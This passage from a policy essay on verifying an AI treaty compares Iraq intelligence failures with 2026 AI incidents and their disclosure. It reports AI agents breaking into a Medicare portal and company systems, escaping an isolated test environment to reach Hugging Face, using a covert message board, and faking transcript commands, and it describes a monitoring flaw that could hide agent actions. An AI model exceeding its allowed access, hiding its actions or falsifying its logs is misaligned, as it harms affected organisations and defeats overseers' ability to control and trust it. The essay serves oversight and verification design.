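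The classified estimate introduced many of its conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess". The public paper often dropped those words, which turned opinions into statements of fact. Both gave figures for Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, but only the classified text included the caveat that the agencies had little specific information about it.

The public paper also obscured who disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's main expertise on uranium centrifuges, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not meant for centrifuges. Readers learned only that "some" specialists held this view, and couldn't tell that they included the government's leading centrifuge experts. The paper omitted Air Force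 intelligence's doubts that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver biological weapons.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, using intercepted conversations and satellite images. He mentioned the dispute over the tubes. His account of mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to debrief themselves. Powell told the Council about several human sources, but not that some intelligence officers had doubts about Curveball.

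UN inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq, where they carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites between late November and mid-March and found no stockpiles or active programmes. Their chief, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully and could not account for some 6,500 chemical bombs. He warned the Council not to assume the missing items still existed, though he didn't rule it out. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about a sale of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt its nuclear programme.

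Publishing the whole estimate would have shown the public much more doubt, but it would not have given them the right answer, since most of the agencies were wrong in the classified version too. Of the problems in the Iraq case, the weapons that Iraq couldn't account for are the most likely to have a counterpart under an AI treaty, because compute accounting will nearly always leave some operations unexplained. A hostile government could accurately quote the number of unexplained operations, leave out the inspectors' caution about what it means, and let the public conclude that a secret training run had used them.

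### How long AI companies took to report incidents

Companies would hold most of the evidence under an AI treaty. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly companies report bad news about their own systems when the decision is largely theirs.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. It was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the public mailbox for reporting security flaws at Services Australia, the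 agency responsible. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the Prime Minister announced it on 24 September.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told the AI developers about the problem in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

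| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Google and the Gemini breaches |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to the company's knowledge | At most 54 days | At most two to three months |
| From the company's knowledge to the public | At least 43 days | At least seven weeks |

The companies gave different reasons. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped. Google did tell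 the authorities and the three affected companies.

Google's reason is the more troubling one for a treaty, because it lets a company that views its own incident favourably prevent others from judging it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed breaches from the same series of tests, so people could have wrongly taken Google's silence to mean that Gemini had done nothing similar.

OpenAI was not the only filter in the Medicare case. The Australian agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, while the minister's staff worried that the company might go public first. On 16 September OpenAI published a new reporting framework with six incident reports, and the Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this was by design, because the framework puts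 cases that affect third parties on a slower track. (The 84 days count from 18 June, the American date of the breach.)

Early accounts can also be incomplete even when no one is hiding anything. When the government announced the breach, the Deputy Prime Minister said that the agent's contacts with three other sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

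These were accidents, and apparently no rule set a deadline for reporting them, so the delays are weak evidence of how a company would behave under a treaty with penalties, and even weaker evidence of how a state would behave if it were cheating on purpose. The sample also includes only incidents that eventually became public. The delays do show what happens when companies are allowed to finish investigating before they tell anyone. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations.

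Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. A duty to report therefore matters most when nobody else is likely to notice a breach, which is also when a failure to report is least likely to be detected.

### What METR could see and publish

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

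OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised security, or whether there had been similar incidents. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They could not extract data from OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

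OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. One such note marks a missing passage on how the unreleased model had been trained and used, so readers know the passage's subject but not its contents.

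The choice of data mattered more than the redactions. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used a covert message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them in the transcripts. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. This was a good test of whether the transcripts were complete, although OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages. The additional visits led the investigators to expand and revise their report substantially.

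Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He argues in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more revealing. OpenAI covered that attack in its own technical report. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI also disclosed in that report that one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. This admission deserves more weight than a reassuring statement would because it was against the company's interest, but it came three months after the event.

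Reviewers' rights to publish have varied since. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that this time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

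In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the agreement with one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

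A treaty inspectorate should have stronger rights than these, since its access would not depend on an invitation. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's goodwill, and mention in a footnote that their work relies on good relationships with companies. But inspectors would also face people trying to deceive them, whereas the researchers Wijk and colleagues interviewed were forthcoming. Six days with a helpful company left large gaps, so a short visit to a hostile site would probably leave larger ones.

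### Choosing the sample and the list

The most valuable remedy is to let the verifier choose what it sees. Five clean audits are nearly worthless as evidence if the inspected party picked them from twenty, but they are strong evidence if the verifier picked them. To choose fairly, the verifier needs a complete list. The operator could give it a numbered list of hashes of all its logs, then hand over only the logs whose numbers the verifier draws. This exposes far less than handing over everything, but some of the logs drawn will contain secrets. A random sample is also likely to miss a rare event such as the Medicare breach, which might have been recorded in only one log in a billion.

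Parties need a duty to report rare events, and the wording of that duty matters. Six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September stating that they "believe each company should implement" certain controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nobody could show a company had broken such a promise. A treaty would need a fixed list of events that a party must report, defined by what happened rather than by how serious the company thinks it was. Under a rule that covered every unauthorised entry into an outside system, Google's reason would not have excused its silence.

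The list should include null results by stating how many checks took place, how many were clean and how many were abandoned. In the example of the 100 checks, the inspectorate would then know that two results were missing and could ask for the meter's repair record. Including null results adds paperwork and produces a steady supply of trivial failures that a hostile newspaper can quote.

Reporting deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a company sees 100 suspicious events a month, of which five are real, and a month of investigation would rule out 90 of the false ones. Reporting everything at once gives the verifier 95 false reports. Waiting for the investigation cuts the false reports to five but delays the real ones by a month. The company could instead send the verifier a confidential notice within days and publish an account later. METR has proposed a similar approach to investigations,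 with a narrow first inquiry that supplies basic facts quickly and a full one that takes weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Someone also has to read the notice promptly, so it should preferably not go to a mailbox that staff check only once a day.

A duty to report every violation it finds gives a company a reason to stop looking. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records. According to Information Age, the company has said its continuing review costs more than $500,000 a day. A treaty that punished late reports without requiring such searches would favour companies that never look. A treaty should therefore specify how much of their records companies must search, and treat violations that companies find and report themselves more leniently than those that inspectors find.

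### Records, shared data and dissent

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the match with every entry that follows. If the operator gives the verifier the latest hash every day, it can't alter earlier entries without the verifier noticing. If Soviet hospitals had done the equivalent with their records, the KGB could still have destroyed the records, but it could not have hidden that they had existed.

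A tamper-evident log protects whatever was written in it, even if it was false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the cases they found were small tests. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the fake commands. Many transcripts also had innocent gaps, often because the agents' software environment had been reset. The log therefore needs to be compared with a second record, such as power readings or network traffic.

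Giving all parties the same data makes it harder for one government to control the interpretation. The IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries within weeks of receiving them from the United States, which had already publicly accused Iraq of seeking uranium from Africa. But sharing raw data can reveal how an intelligence service works, and under an AI treaty it would show every party its rivals' data centres. A joint technical panel that examines the data for all parties would reduce that exposure, but rival governments would have to trust its members.

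Verifiers should also publish how often each method raises false alarms, so that readers can tell whether a reported number of alarms is more than errors alone would produce. But precise error rates help a violator judge how much it can hide. If verifiers instead published a range for each type of instrument and kept the thresholds at particular sites secret, readers would still get most of the benefit.

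Publishing dissent would have helped over Iraq, provided that readers learned who disagreed and what they knew about the subject. It also gives every government a minority opinion to quote. Panel members from rival states might dissent predictably along national lines, and readers would learn to ignore them. A member's dissent from their own government's position would be far more informative.

Staff can reveal what these procedures miss. Two pathologists took a personal risk to preserve the hidden tissue samples in Sverdlovsk, but outsiders saw them only after the Soviet state had collapsed. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes, so that employees can report suspected violations to the verifier without making trade secrets public. A rule like Apollo's, under which the company must confirm what its employees said before anyone publishes it, is reasonable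 for a voluntary review. In a treaty, it would let the inspected party silence its own witnesses unless the inspectorate could act on their reports without publishing them.

### Confidential findings and public trust

Many of these remedies conflict with the strict confidentiality that would make inspections acceptable. The safest compliance test gives the verifier only a yes or no answer. Governments may accept that answer if their own experts have examined the equipment. Citizens and members of parliament would get the same answer without having examined anything, and after Iraq many people will not accept official assurances based on secret evidence.

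Distrust of this kind limits what better instruments can achieve. Suppose an honest expert panel would clear 95% of complying parties and 10% of cheating ones. People think there is a 10% chance that a party is cheating, and the panel then announces that it is complying. If they are sure the panel is honest, the chance of cheating falls to about 1%. If they think there is a 20% chance that the panel would clear the party whatever it found, the chance of cheating falls only to about 3%. Perfect instruments would lower that only to about 2%, because the doubt about the panel would remain.

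A verifier can reduce the doubt without revealing the secret data. It can publish its testing program and let anyone try it on invented cases. It can also arrange for cooperating companies to stage violations at unannounced times, and report how many its inspectors caught. The staged violations must resemble real ones, or the results will overstate the inspectors' ability to detect violations. Signatures from the inspected party's rivals would also help, since a rival has little reason to certify compliance falsely unless both governments want to preserve a failing treaty.

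Sealed records that open after a fixed period would let historians check the panel's work. The documents on the Medicare breach reached parliament about two months after the announcement, while outsiders needed more than a decade to get the evidence from Sverdlovsk. The prospect of exposure might keep a panel honest even if nobody can read the file for ten years. But the file may reveal secrets that still matter when it opens, and a government that expects better AI to extract more from old data will want it to contain very little.
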